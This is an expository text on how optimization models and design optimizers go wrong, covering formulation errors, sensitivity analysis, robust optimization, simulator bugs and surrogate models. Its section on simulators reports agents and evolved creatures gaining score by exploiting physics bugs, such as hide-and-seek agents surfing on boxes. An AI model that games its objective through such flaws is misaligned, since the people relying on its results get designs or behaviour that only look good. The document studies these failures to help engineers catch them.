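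Unit errors are also hard to catch. Suppose a formulation multiplies Farm 2's corn yield by 56. Raising the yield still raises the profit, so the formulation passes every test that changes one number at a time. A test that swaps all the figures for two interchangeable products can expose such an error, and in Li and Hai's experiments it caught nearly 39 percent of them. Swapping doesn't help if the wrong yield is in the data itself. *AlphaOPT* (2025) analyzed language models' formulation errors and found that unit mistakes made up 12 percent of one category.

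Another language model can also review a formulation. Li and Hai asked DeepSeek-V4-flash to judge 132 altered formulations and 60 correct ones. It rejected 92 percent of the altered ones, a much better detection rate than the automatic tests achieved. But it also raised many false alarms, rejecting 20 percent of the correct formulations and some with harmless changes. The reviewer could compare each formulation with a complete statement of the problem, whereas in practice the statement often lacks a requirement that the customer hasn't mentioned.

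### Errors that the loop misses

The loop works best when a mistake makes the solution obviously absurd to someone who knows the work, when solving again takes little time or effort, and when nobody acts on a plan before that person has reviewed it. McCarl's yield error cost nothing because the 800 acres of corn were never planted. If the farms had rented the land and planted the corn, they would have lost about $18,000, and the modeler could not have corrected the plan until the next season.

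A smaller mistake would be much harder to notice. Suppose someone types Farm 2's corn yield as 148 bushels instead of 128. The solver returns a plan with 157 cattle on Farm 1 and 100 acres of corn on Farm 2, with a forecast profit of about $19,500. Land on Farm 2 is worth $99 an acre in this solution, close to its rent, so budgeting would not reveal anything strange. At the correct yield, the plan earns about $14,900. The farmers may never trace the shortfall to the typing error, since a poor harvest would explain it just as well.

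Some errors appear only under untested conditions. *OptiLoop* (2026), which tests and repairs formulations written by language models, found that many of the errors left after its checks were of this kind, in formulations that behaved reasonably near the conditions it had tested. Human modelers make similar errors, as in the storage models that go wrong only when electricity prices are negative.

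Organizations do put faulty models into use. Brown and Rosenthal say they have had "an astonishing number of opportunities" to work on models that were already implemented but performing badly, some with strange results. They don't say how much damage those models did. They also note that few analysts admit to failures, and that presentations for the Edelman Award, the INFORMS prize for applied work, rarely discuss the failures along the way. Published cases therefore favor successes, and we can't use them to estimate reliably how often organizations carry out a plan that looks reasonable but is wrong.

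## Testing whether a solution hangs on fragile data

Nobody would have questioned the farm plan that came from a corn yield of 148 bushels instead of 128, because everything in it looked normal. To guard against small errors like this, modelers change the numbers in the formulation slightly. They can then solve the problem again to see whether the best plan changes, or keep the old plan and see how it would perform. A plan can look safe on one of these tests and fail badly on the other.

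### Where shadow prices come from

According to Higle and Wallace's *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* (2003), most commercial solvers can print a sensitivity report with the solution. The report typically lists the shadow prices and the range over which each one holds. The solver calculates these from the constraints that bind at the best plan. At the printer factory, those are the limits on the color team and the tray machine.

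Write s for the color team's unused capacity and t for the unused slots on the tray machine. Then:

```
C       =  20 − s
B       =  35 − C − t   =  15 + s − t
profit  =  200C + 70B   =  5,050 − 130s − 70t
```

Neither s nor t can be negative, so profit is highest when both are zero, which gives the plan of 20 color and 15 black-and-white printers. Variables that the solver sets to zero are called nonbasic. The ones it then calculates from the equations (here C, B and the black-and-white team's unused capacity) form the optimal basis.

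To find the shadow prices, replace the two limits with letters, K for the color team and T for the tray machine:

```
C       =  K − s
B       =  T − K + s − t
profit  =  130K + 70T − 130s − 70t
```

One more slot on the tray machine adds $70 to profit. Capacity for one more color printer adds $130 because the company earns $200 on the color printer but gives up a black-and-white one worth $70. The limit of 30 black-and-white printers does not appear in the profit formula, so its shadow price is zero.

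These prices hold only while the basis gives a feasible plan. With s and t at zero, the company makes T − K black-and-white printers, and this number has to be between 0 and 30. If K stays at 20, T can be anywhere from 20 to 50. If T stays at 35, K can be anywhere from 5 to 35.

| Limit | Shadow price | Range | Value of a unit below the range | Value of a unit above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
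| Tray machine (now 35) | $70 | 20 to 50 | $200 | $0 |
| Color team (now 20) | $130 | 5 to 35 | $200 | $0 |
| Black-and-white team (now 30) | $0 | 15 or more | $70 | – |

With fewer than 20 tray slots, the company would use them all for color printers, so losing another slot would cost $200. With more than 50, both teams are working at full capacity and the extra slots stay empty. If the color team can make fewer than 5 printers, the tray machine has slots to spare, so another color printer displaces nothing and adds the full $200. If the team can make more than 35, color printers already fill the machine, so extra color capacity adds nothing.

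Suppose the company is thinking of buying a tray machine with 60 slots. It can use only 15 of the 25 extra slots, so at $70 per slot the gain is $1,050 a day, not the $1,750 it would get if it could use all 25.

Shadow prices also show whether a new product is worth making. Suppose a third team could make a label printer that earns $120 but takes two slots on the tray machine. Those slots are worth $140, so each label printer would lower total profit by $20, an amount called its reduced cost.

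There are ranges for the profits too. If a color printer earns p and a black-and-white one earns q, the formula for profit becomes

```
profit  =  (p − q)K + qT − (p − q)s − qt
```

The plan therefore stays best as long as p is at least q and q is at least zero. A sensitivity report usually gives this as two separate ranges, $70 or more for a color printer and $0 to $200 for a black-and-white one. Each range assumes the other figure is correct. If color printers really earn $120 and black-and-white ones $150, both figures are within their ranges, but the best plan becomes 5 color and 30 black-and-white.

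### When the report depends on the solver

Two binding constraints are enough to determine a corner in the printer problem. If the company buys a tray machine that handles exactly 50 printers a day, three constraints meet at the new best plan of 20 color and 30 black-and-white. Modelers call such a solution degenerate. Two different bases now give the same plan but different shadow prices, and the solver may report either set:

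| | Color team | Black-and-white team | Tray machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible report | $130 | $0 | $70 |
| The other possible report | $200 | $70 | $0 |
| Actual gain from one more unit | $130 | $0 | $0 |
| Actual loss from one unit fewer | $200 | $70 | $70 |

A manager who sees the first report might pay for a 51st tray slot that nobody can use. One who sees the second might expand the black-and-white team, which is also pointless unless the tray machine gets another slot. The plan stays best at any positive profit per color printer, because both teams are already making as many printers as they can, but the first report would wrongly list $70 as the minimum.

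Reports can also mislead when several plans tie for best. If both kinds of printer earn $100, any plan for 35 printers within the two teams' limits earns $3,500. A solver that returns 20 color and 15 black-and-white will report that the profit on a color printer can rise without changing the plan but cannot fall, while a solver that returns 5 and 30 will report the opposite. The only hint that other plans are just as good is a shadow price of zero on a binding constraint.

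### Ninety problems with slightly wrong numbers

A sensitivity report shows how the best plan and its profit change when the data change. But a company that doesn't know about an error in its data will carry out the old plan. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied this case in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. They solved 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a library of problems for testing solvers, then made small random changes to the coefficients and checked whether the original solutions still satisfied the constraints.

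Ben-Tal and Nemirovski judged which coefficients were uncertain by their appearance. A coefficient of 1 may reflect the structure of the problem, while one like −8.598819 is probably a measurement or a forecast. Their later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002), gives the exact rule. They left a coefficient unchanged if it appeared in an equation or equaled a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less, and they changed the others by up to 0.01 percent.

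In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution then violated at least one constraint by more than half of the constraint's limit. In six of these, the violation was larger than the limit itself (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009, *Robust Optimization*). In *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, Roos and den Hertog (2017) report that 27 of the 90 solutions could severely violate a constraint when the errors were as large as 1 percent.

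The worst case was a problem called PILOT4, which has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One of its constraints was off by 210,000 percent. Ben-Tal and colleagues explain how such things happen using a milder violation from the same problem. The constraint requires one variable minus a weighted sum of others to be at least 23.4, and at the solution it binds:

```
104,958.3 − 104,934.9 = 23.4
```

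The variable on the left has a coefficient of 1, which is presumably exact. The number subtracted from it is the sum of seven terms with coefficients such as 8.598819. If the true coefficients are all 0.1 percent larger, the sum rises by about 105 and the result falls from 23.4 to −81.5. The solution then falls short by about 450 percent of the required amount. If the errors are random and independent, some cancel out, but the solution still has an 18 percent chance of falling short by more than 150 percent.

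The percentages look so large partly because Ben-Tal and Nemirovski divided each violation by the constraint's limit, which here is tiny compared with the quantities involved. A shortfall of 105 might be serious or trivial depending on what the constraint stands for, and someone carrying out the plan might be able to make up for it. NETLIB is not a representative sample of the models organizations use, so we can't infer from the 14 percent how many of those are fragile. But the study does show that a modeler cannot assume tiny errors in the data will have tiny effects.

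The problem would remain even with perfect data, because people can rarely carry out a plan exactly. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that missing a planned quantity by some percentage affects a constraint in the same way as an error of that percentage in the quantity's coefficient.

### Whether sensitivity analysis is any use

Brown and Rosenthal recommend that modelers who are unsure about their data change it and solve the model again, as many times as necessary. They call classical sensitivity analysis, which is often recommended instead, "bunk". They say that shadow prices and ranges are little help in predicting what happens when all the inputs change, and that few practical models are purely linear anyway. They estimated in 2008 that better methods had made solvers at least 10,000 times faster in 15 years, even without counting faster computers. A modeler can therefore usually answer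 a client's question soon after the client asks it.

In *Decision making under uncertainty* (2000), Stein Wallace, a specialist in planning under uncertainty, disputes the customary claim that a solution is fairly safe if its basis stays optimal over a large range of data. His objection also applies to re-solving the model with different data. However many variants a modeler solves, the solver treats the numbers in each one as certain. Flexibility has no value when the future is known, so the solver will never accept a worse objective value to gain flexibility.

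Higle and Wallace illustrate this with a furniture company called Dakota. A desk sells for $60 and costs $42.40 to make, a table sells for $40 and costs $27.80, and a chair sells for $10 and costs $10.60. The costs are all for lumber and labor. Demand is uncertain:

| | Low (30% chance) | Most likely (40%) | High (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desks | 50 | 150 | 250 | 150 |
| Tables | 20 | 110 | 250 | 125 |
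| Chairs | 200 | 225 | 500 | 300 |

For average demand, the best plan is 150 desks, 125 tables and no chairs, with a forecast profit of $4,165. Sensitivity analysis makes this plan look very safe, because at any level of demand it is best to make all the desks and tables Dakota can sell and no chairs, which lose 60 cents each.

But suppose Dakota has to make the furniture before it knows the demand. The plan for average demand costs $9,835. If demand is low, sales bring in only $3,800 and the company loses $6,035. Over the three cases, the plan earns an average of $865, about a fifth of the forecast. Making 50 desks and 110 tables gives the highest average profit, $1,142. If Dakota knew the demand in advance, a different plan would be better in each of the three cases.

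Chairs become useful if Dakota has to buy lumber and labor in advance but can decide what to make after it learns the demand. Its best choice is to buy enough for 80 desks and 110 tables. If demand is low, the company makes 50 desks, 20 tables and 200 chairs. It has already paid for the materials and labor, so every chair brings in $10 that it would not otherwise get. The chairs reduce its loss from $2,650 to $650. The average profit is now $1,730. Solving the original problem for every possible demand would never produce a plan that includes chairs.

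Re-solving works much better in this example if the modeler also tests each plan under the other demand levels. The plan for low demand earns $1,124 at every demand level, only $18 less than the best plan when Dakota must choose production before it knows demand. If Dakota can choose production after it knows demand, buying for the most likely demand earns an average of $1,702, only $28 less than the best plan. That average falls to $1,102 if Dakota doesn't make chairs when demand is low. The modeler can find the option of making chairs by fixing the purchases and solving again for production alone, but first has to realize that purchasing and production are decided at different times.

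Classical sensitivity analysis is easier to defend as a way of understanding and checking a model. Higle and Wallace accept it when an organization will know all the data before it decides and only wants to prepare. D. J. Pannell's *Sensitivity analysis of normative economic models* (1997) lists communication and model development among the uses of sensitivity analysis. Shadow prices help show which numbers are worth checking, since a small error in a limit with a shadow price of zero usually makes no difference.

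An absurd shadow price can also help the modeler find a mistake, as it did in McCarl's farm model. Even Brown and Rosenthal tell modelers to work out what their shadow prices mean, and to look more closely at the formulation if the prices make no sense.

### Plans that are almost as good

To see whether the objective omits something people care about, which changing the data does not show, a modeler can look for plans that score nearly as well as the best one but differ from it in other ways. Brown and Rosenthal suggest, for example, finding the highest possible value of one aim, then accepting perhaps 90 percent of it in order to pursue another.

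At the printer factory, 90 percent of the maximum profit is $4,545. The modeler could require at least that much and then minimize the total number of printers, to see how much time the company could free up on the tray machine:

```
minimize    C + B
subject to  200C + 70B ≥ 4,545
```

with the original constraints still in place. In whole printers, the solver returns 20 color and 8 black-and-white, for $4,560. Altogether, 20 of the 531 possible plans earn enough to qualify. Suppose the production manager sees a few of them and prefers the one with only 28 printers, because the tray machine tends to break down when it runs all day. The modeler has then learned about a cost that was missing from the objective. DeJans's planners likewise had several near-optimal plans to choose from.

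In a model with many yes-or-no decisions, the next-best plan may be almost identical to the best one, so the modeler has to force the solver to return something different. Suppose a company is choosing among five warehouse sites, and the best plan is to open only sites 1 and 2. Write y₁ to y₅ for the five decisions, with 1 for open and 0 for closed, and add the constraint

```
(1 − y₁) + (1 − y₂) + y₃ + y₄ + y₅ ≥ 3
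```

The left side counts the decisions that differ from the original plan, so the new plan has to change at least three. Brown and Rosenthal recommend forcing plans to differ in this way when a client wants several courses of action to judge.

The search can also find a less fragile plan. When both kinds of printer earn $100, each of the two best corner plans has one team working at its limit. Making 12 color printers and 23 black-and-white ones earns the same $3,500 and leaves both teams some room for absences. Roos and den Hertog describe a systematic way to find such plans. The modeler sets the worst acceptable value of the objective, and the solver searches for the plan that minimizes the expected constraint violation under the least favorable probabilities that fit what the modeler knows about the data.

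### Constraints that nobody wrote

These tests vary a model's data, so they don't check whether a constraint is missing. Ben-Tal and colleagues say their approach applies when a modeler can separate a problem's numbers, which may be uncertain, from its structure, which is known in advance.

Suppose again that the modeler doesn't know about the tray machine, so the solver returns the plan for 50 printers and $6,100 a day. By the usual tests, this plan looks safer than the correct one. It remains optimal as long as both types of printer earn a profit, while the correct plan stops being optimal if a color printer earns less than a black-and-white one. Looking at near-optimal plans wouldn't reveal the error either, because every plan that earns at least 90 percent of $6,100 requires 42 or more printers a day. The production manager would immediately reject all of these plans, but the modeler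 could change every number in the formulation without discovering that the machine exists.

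## Design optimizers and errors in physical simulations

Engineers who design a bracket or a wing describe its shape with a list of numbers and run a physical simulation to calculate its stiffness or drag, because they usually have no formula for its performance like the one for the printer factory's profit. A design optimizer automates the search for a good shape. It generates a shape, runs the simulation to score it, and uses the score to generate a better one.

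Some simulations also calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score changes with each number in the list. The optimizer can then adjust every number slightly in the direction that improves the score. Without a gradient, it can use selection, which means keeping the best of many designs, making randomly altered copies of them and scoring the copies.

Because a computer can't calculate what happens at every point of an object at every moment, simulations divide the object into small pieces and time into short steps, and approximate what happens within each. This is called discretization. The approximation may be accurate for ordinary designs and inaccurate for strange ones, so an optimizer may find a strange design that performs well only in the simulation.

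Engineers can respond with a specific repair, which blocks one bad design or fixes one bug, or a general repair, which deals with a whole class of errors. Specific repairs are usually quicker, but the optimizer can still find a similar error elsewhere.

### Checkerboards that seem stiff

Topology optimization is a way to choose where to put material in a structure. The engineer marks out a region, says how much material is available and divides the region into a mesh of small squares called finite elements. The optimizer chooses which squares to fill, often to make the structure as stiff as possible. The problem is too hard to solve for large meshes if every square must be either full or empty, so a common method gives each square a density between 0 and 1 and makes its stiffness proportional to the density raised to a power. If the power is 3, a half-dense square uses half the material of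 a full one but has only an eighth of the stiffness, which pushes the optimizer toward squares that are full or empty.

The solutions often contained patches in which full and empty squares alternated like a checkerboard. *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization* (Díaz and Sigmund, 1995) compared the calculated stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the checkerboard's was artificially high. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) reports that researchers once believed the patches were some sort of optimal microstructure, which was plausible because adding more holes without changing the total amount of material generally makes a structure more efficient.

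The simplest square element has four nodes, one at each corner. The simulation calculates how the nodes move and interpolates the movement between them. Suppose someone stretches a checkerboard sheet evenly. Two full squares meet diagonally at each node and pull on it equally in opposite directions. These forces balance, so in the simulation each full square resists as strongly as it would in a solid sheet. Half the squares are full, so the checkerboard comes out half as stiff as a solid sheet. The same material spread evenly at half density has an eighth of the solid sheet's stiffness, so the checkerboard appears four times as stiff.

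In reality, the full squares touch only at their corners. All the force would have to pass through those points, and the material around them would stretch much more than the rest. Four-node elements can't represent this uneven stretching.

Sigmund and Petersson reviewed several repairs and advised against smoothing the finished picture, which many commercial programs did automatically, because smoothing hides the pattern without correcting the calculation. Elements with eight or nine nodes mostly prevent checkerboards but take much more computing time. They can also fail if the density is raised to too high a power, which makes evenly spread material look worse by comparison. In one of Díaz and Sigmund's examples, the power had to be below 2.29.

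Sigmund's own repair was a filter that changes the gradient. Write ρ for a square's density and g for how much the structure would gain from a little more material there. The filter replaces the gain at square k with a weighted average over all squares i within a distance r:

```
filtered gain at k  =  Σ Hᵢρᵢgᵢ / (ρₖ Σ Hᵢ),   where Hᵢ = r − distance from k to i
```

Suppose the densities alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, with a gain of 1 for the lighter squares and 2 for the denser ones. Without a filter, the optimizer would move material from the lighter squares to the denser ones and sharpen the checkerboard. If r is 1.4 times the width of a square, each square gets a weight of 1.4 and its four side neighbors get 0.4 each. The filtered gains are 2.07 for the lighter squares and 1.29 for the denser ones, so the optimizer evens out the densities.

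The filter also helps keep the design from depending on the mesh. When Sigmund and Petersson refined the mesh for a beam from 600 elements to 5,400, the optimizer returned a much more detailed structure, because smaller elements allowed more holes. If r is a fixed physical length, the filter suppresses details smaller than r on any mesh. This makes it a general fix, though it also tends to remove thin bars that might be useful.

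In 1998, the filter still lacked a proof. Sigmund and Petersson warned that with such methods "one simply produces pictures that people want to see", without knowing what problem the computer has solved. For a version that filters the densities instead of the gradient, *Filters in topology optimization* (Bourdin, 2001) proved that the filtered problem has a solution and that the finite-element results converge as the mesh gets finer.

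### Airfoils that work at one lift coefficient

An optimizer can also produce a bad design when the simulation is accurate but covers too few conditions. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) that he had designed in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. He set the optimizer to minimize drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. The lift coefficient measures lift relative to the wing's area and the density and speed of the air, so an aircraft needs a higher one when it flies more slowly.

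The optimizer made the airfoil impossibly thin when there were no limits on its shape. After several attempts, Drela settled on constraints for its thickness, the angles of its edges and how much the air could twist it. The optimizer then reduced drag by 13 percent using 40 free parameters.

Drela next calculated the drag at other lift coefficients that the optimization had not included. The drag improved only near 1.25, and the range of improvement shrank almost to nothing as he added parameters. For practical purposes, the optimized airfoil was considerably worse than the original.

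On a wing like this, the air separates from the surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches farther back, leaving a bubble that adds drag. The optimizer had added a small bump to the surface that filled the bubble. But the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift coefficients, the air separated from the bump and formed an even larger bubble. At higher ones, the air became turbulent too early, and the wing soon stalled.

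Drela points out that the optimizer had correctly solved the problem he gave it, so a more accurate simulation would not have helped. He therefore tried multipoint design, which scores each shape under several conditions. The new objective was to minimize

```
(1/3) × drag at 1.0  +  (2/3) × drag at 1.5
```

The resulting airfoil had two bumps, one for each lift coefficient, and performed well at 1.0 and 1.5 but poorly between them. The objective no longer included drag at 1.25, so a bump that increased it did not hurt the score. The airfoil was still worse than the original in practice, though by less. With six lift coefficients from 0.8 to 1.6, the optimizer made six bumps. The losses between the sampled values were much smaller, but Drela called the solution "rather silly", and the shape would have been difficult to build.

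Drela found a similar pattern with an airfoil for much faster aircraft. Optimizing it for 74 percent of the speed of sound (Mach 0.74) removed a shock wave and cut drag by 37 percent, but increased drag at lower speeds. Optimizing for Mach 0.68 as well produced two slight bumps and no improvement above Mach 0.74. He judged the airfoil optimized for four speeds, from Mach 0.68 to 0.76, an attractive improvement on the original, apart from a few features such as a rather thin trailing edge.

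Adding one condition protects performance only near that condition. Drela's general rule is that the number of conditions should grow in proportion to the number of design parameters. More parameters allow narrower bumps, each of which helps over a smaller range, so the conditions have to be closer together. As they get closer, the bumps eventually merge into a smooth surface. Every condition needs its own simulation, so adding conditions takes more computation. Engineers can instead use fewer parameters or limit the surface's curvature, but they may then miss a better design.

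Multipoint design can also use a constraint instead of an average. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes minimizing drag at one Mach number while limiting it at another. Unlike an average, the limit prevents the optimizer from accepting excess drag at the second Mach number to reduce it at the first, but drag at other Mach numbers remains unconstrained.

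### Simulator bugs and evolutionary search

Evolutionary search doesn't need gradients, so it can exploit even an abrupt error in a simulator. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected firsthand accounts of such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. One came from Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in his 1994 work. When he selected for swimming, some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

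The simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, this multiplies the energy of the motion at every step by

```
1 + (ωh)²
```

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the part swings. If ωh is 0.01, the part gains only 0.01 percent of its energy per step. If the part swings 50 times as fast, it gains 25 percent. Ordinary movements looked fine, but twitching supplied free energy. Another bug threw creatures into the air when they knocked two of their own corners together.

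After Sims patched these bugs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Shorter time steps or a more accurate method would fix the swimming error more generally than penalizing twitches of one particular limb, because either change would reduce the false energy for every kind of body.

In another case, William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists had a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, but the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to prevent this impossible result. The next search found another low-energy arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Their patch had excluded one impossible arrangement, but the model was still unreliable for other arrangements unlike those they had tested. As in Dantzig's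 diet problem, where molasses replaced bran, the optimizer moved to another option that the model wrongly favored.

### Robots trained in simulators

Many robotics researchers now train a policy, a rule for choosing a robot's movements, by trial and error in a simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2020 experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. At first, the hiders won by picking up a wall and running away with it forever. The researchers then enclosed the play area and penalized agents for leaving it. Later, the seekers got into the hiders' shelters by riding on top of boxes. They could do this because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders also found an angle at which they could push ramps out through the walls.

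Testing on a real robot can expose simulator errors that look normal on screen. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a small four-legged robot. Some early policies scored well by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, which moved it forward in the simulator but not in reality. The researchers sent rapid commands to the simulated motors, checked whether the robot slid along the floor, and adjusted the softness and damping of its contact with the ground until the sliding stopped. This fix was fairly general because it addressed sliding from any rapid movement, not just the jitter of one policy.

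When they later tried a range of policies on the real robot, all of them walked in the right direction, but the policy that was fastest in simulation came only sixth. The simulator was good enough to produce working policies but not to identify the best one.

Simulator errors can also make a good policy look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a robot that put a can in the right place, after which the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second in one time step, although no part of the robot was touching it. The researchers' tool flags such jumps, replays the episode exactly, and then runs it again with one simulation setting changed to help show whether the policy or the simulator caused the failure.

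*Rigid Body Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used an optimizer to look for simulation errors on purpose. Many simulators treat stiff objects as perfectly rigid. The researchers varied an object's materials and internal structure so that it behaved exactly like a reference object in a rigid simulator, but as differently as possible in a more accurate simulator that lets objects bend. The materials were physically reasonable, so a simulator can misjudge even a plausible design.

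Newer differentiable simulators supply gradients that make it practical to adjust many parameters at once. However, the review *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that simulators with the same physical model can give meaningfully different gradients, and that even an exact gradient may not help the optimizer make progress.

The objective can also fail to reveal an error. *What a Drop Reveals* (2026) tested methods that estimate a soft object's material properties from a video of it falling. One of them, PhysDreamer, adjusts its estimates until the simulation matches the video. Over 80 drops, its average distance from the correct material values rose from 0.677 to 1.203, but its own image-matching score did not reveal the problem. Different materials can look almost the same in a video, so the optimizer could move away from the correct values without a penalty. *On the Numerical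 Reliability of Differentiable Physics-Based Optimization for Robotic Material Manipulation* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also found that changing the objective changed which solution scored better on an independent measure.

One general precaution is to vary the simulation. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) cites earlier work by Jakobi and others showing that careful validation and suitable noise reduce the gap between simulated and real robots. Developers can also train a policy across many values of friction, weight and other properties, much as multipoint design scores an airfoil under many conditions. A trick that depends on one exact value then no longer improves the policy's score. But this works only if the error changes with the settings. Varying the load on a bracket would not have removed the checkerboards, because simulations with four-node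 elements overestimate the checkerboards' stiffness whatever the direction of the load.

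## Design optimizers and surrogate models

A design optimizer may need to score thousands of designs, and a single run of an accurate simulation can take hours. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) studied power modules, which switch large currents in electric cars. Each simulation took an average of 2.9 hours, and one search for a good design scored 20,000 candidates. Simulating them all one after another would have taken more than six years.

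Engineers therefore often search a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to the results of a slow simulation. They choose designs spread over the range of options, run the full simulation on each, and fit a statistical model that predicts the result from the numbers describing the design. Yeh's designs varied in the thickness of two copper layers and a ceramic layer and in the choice of ceramic. Out of 180 combinations, Yeh simulated 60 that covered the options evenly, then used 48 to fit the surrogates and 12 to test them. Three separate surrogates predicted how much the module would warp during manufacture, the stress in the ceramic, and the strain in the solder. Each prediction took milliseconds.

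### Why a good test result is not enough

Engineers usually judge a surrogate by its accuracy on held-out designs, which they have simulated but not used for fitting. These designs come from the same range as the rest of the data, but an optimizer may search far outside it.

Suppose an engineer can thicken part of a wing by x millimeters, where x is between 0 and 4, and the full simulation gives a drag of

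```
100 − 10x + x³
```

The engineer doesn't know this formula and can only run the simulation for particular values of x. The drag is 100 at x = 0 and 91 at x = 1, so the engineer fits the straight line 100 − 9x. For a held-out design with x = 0.5, the line predicts 95.5 and the simulation gives 95.1, so the fit looks excellent. But the line is lowest at x = 4, where it predicts 64 and the simulation gives 124. The best design is near x = 1.8, with a drag of 87.8.

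Real design problems have many more variables, so the data cover much less of the space. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) designed metal surfaces that block some radio frequencies and let others through. Each surface repeats a pattern of metal and empty squares on an 18-by-18 grid. The symmetry they required still leaves about 35 trillion possible patterns. They spent two months simulating 10,000 random ones and trained a neural network on 8,000 of them. Its average error on held-out patterns was only 0.02 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 means the wave passes through completely.

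They then ran 100 searches for a surface that blocks a band of frequencies and 100 for one that lets only a band through. Most searches found a pattern that the network predicted would come within 0.05 of the target. In the full simulation, only 10 percent of the searches for a blocking surface had found a pattern within even 0.1 of the target, and none of the searches for a passing surface had.

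A held-out test can easily miss errors like these. If the network wrongly rates one pattern in a million as excellent, a test on 1,000 random patterns has a 99.9 percent chance of including no such patterns. The search, however, could find any of the 35 million wrongly rated patterns.

The search method made things worse by moving a group of candidates toward the best-scoring pattern found so far. One pattern with a falsely good score could therefore attract the whole group for the rest of the run. When Xue and colleagues let each candidate follow only its own best score, 28 percent of the searches for a blocking surface and 99 percent of the searches for a passing surface succeeded.

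In *HFORD*, a paper on designing inductors for computer chips, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this failure the "optimization illusion". A surrogate that did well on held-out data predicts almost no error for the chosen design, but the full simulation shows a large one. They expect this especially near the limits of achievable performance, where optimizers tend to search and ordinary samples are rare.

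### Simulating the chosen design

The simplest safeguard is to run the full simulation on the chosen design, add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and search again. This is much like the reformulation loop, with a simulation in place of the person who inspects the solution.

In the wing example, the engineer now has results for x = 0, 1 and 4, and can fit the curve 100 − 14x + 5x² through them. Its lowest point is at x = 1.4, with a predicted drag of 90.2. The simulation gives 88.7, lower than for any earlier design. Simulating the bad design at x = 4 was useful because it supplied data where the surrogate was most wrong.

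Yeh ran the full simulation on 13 designs that the optimizers selected. The warpage predictions were off by an average of 0.5 percent, and the best design warped 4.8 percent less than the best of the original 60. The stress predictions were much less accurate. For the designs with the lowest predicted stress, the surrogate predicted about 9.6 megapascals, below the original data's minimum of 10.55. The simulation gave about 12.9, so the surrogate underestimated the stress by 26 percent.

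The optimizers had gone to the edges of the design space, where Yeh had little data. Depending on the optimizer, 69 to 82 percent of the designs on the final list had at least one layer within 1 percent of its thickness limit.

Yeh then twice added simulated designs and searched again. The error in predicted stress fell to 1 to 3 percent for designs that balanced all three aims, and to about 10 percent for those chosen for low stress, but no confirmed design had less stress than the best of the original 60. Some of the remaining error may come from the full simulation, since its stress figures changed by up to 16 percent on a finer mesh.

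Yeh's stress surrogate was already poor on the held-out designs, explaining only about 31 percent of the variation among them, so the case is not a clear example of an accurate surrogate failing at the optimum. However, an engineer who had relied on cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the surrogate to part of the 48 designs and tests it on the rest, would have seen 81 percent.

Checking designs during the search can work better than waiting until the end. Xue and colleagues simulated one pattern at each step and steered the candidates toward patterns that had done well. About half of their searches for a blocking surface succeeded, as did all of their searches for a passing surface. Simulating every candidate raised the success rate for blocking surfaces to 79 percent but took three to nine times as long.

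### Expected improvement

An engineer who always simulates the design with the best prediction may keep searching one small area and never discover that the surrogate is too pessimistic elsewhere. Efficient global optimization, one of the earlier methods that Yeh describes, instead chooses each new design by its expected improvement. This requires the surrogate to supply both a prediction μ and a standard error σ, which is usually small near designs the engineer has already simulated and larger far from them.

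Write f for the lowest drag found so far, and suppose the drag of a new design is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The improvement is the amount by which the new drag is below f, or zero if it is higher. Averaging this over the normal distribution gives

```
expected improvement  =  (f − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z),   where z = (f − μ)/σ
```

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The expected improvement rises when the prediction gets better and also when the uncertainty gets larger. If the lowest drag so far is 88, two new designs might compare like this:

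| | Predicted drag | Standard error | z | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 86 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Design B | 89 | 10 | −0.1 | 3.5 |

The engineer simulates B next, although its predicted drag is higher than the current best of 88. B has a 46 percent chance of beating 88 and could beat it by a lot. If B turns out badly, the engineer has wasted only one simulation. This reasoning holds only because the engineer can check B before building the wing.

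### Trust regions

A trust region limits how far each step of the search can go from a design that the engineer has already simulated. The optimizer finds the design with the best prediction within that distance, and the engineer runs the full simulation on it. The next distance depends on the ratio

```
ratio  =  actual gain / predicted gain
```

For example, the rule might halve the distance if the ratio is below 1/4, double it if the ratio is above 3/4, and otherwise leave it unchanged. The search moves to the new design only if it really is better.

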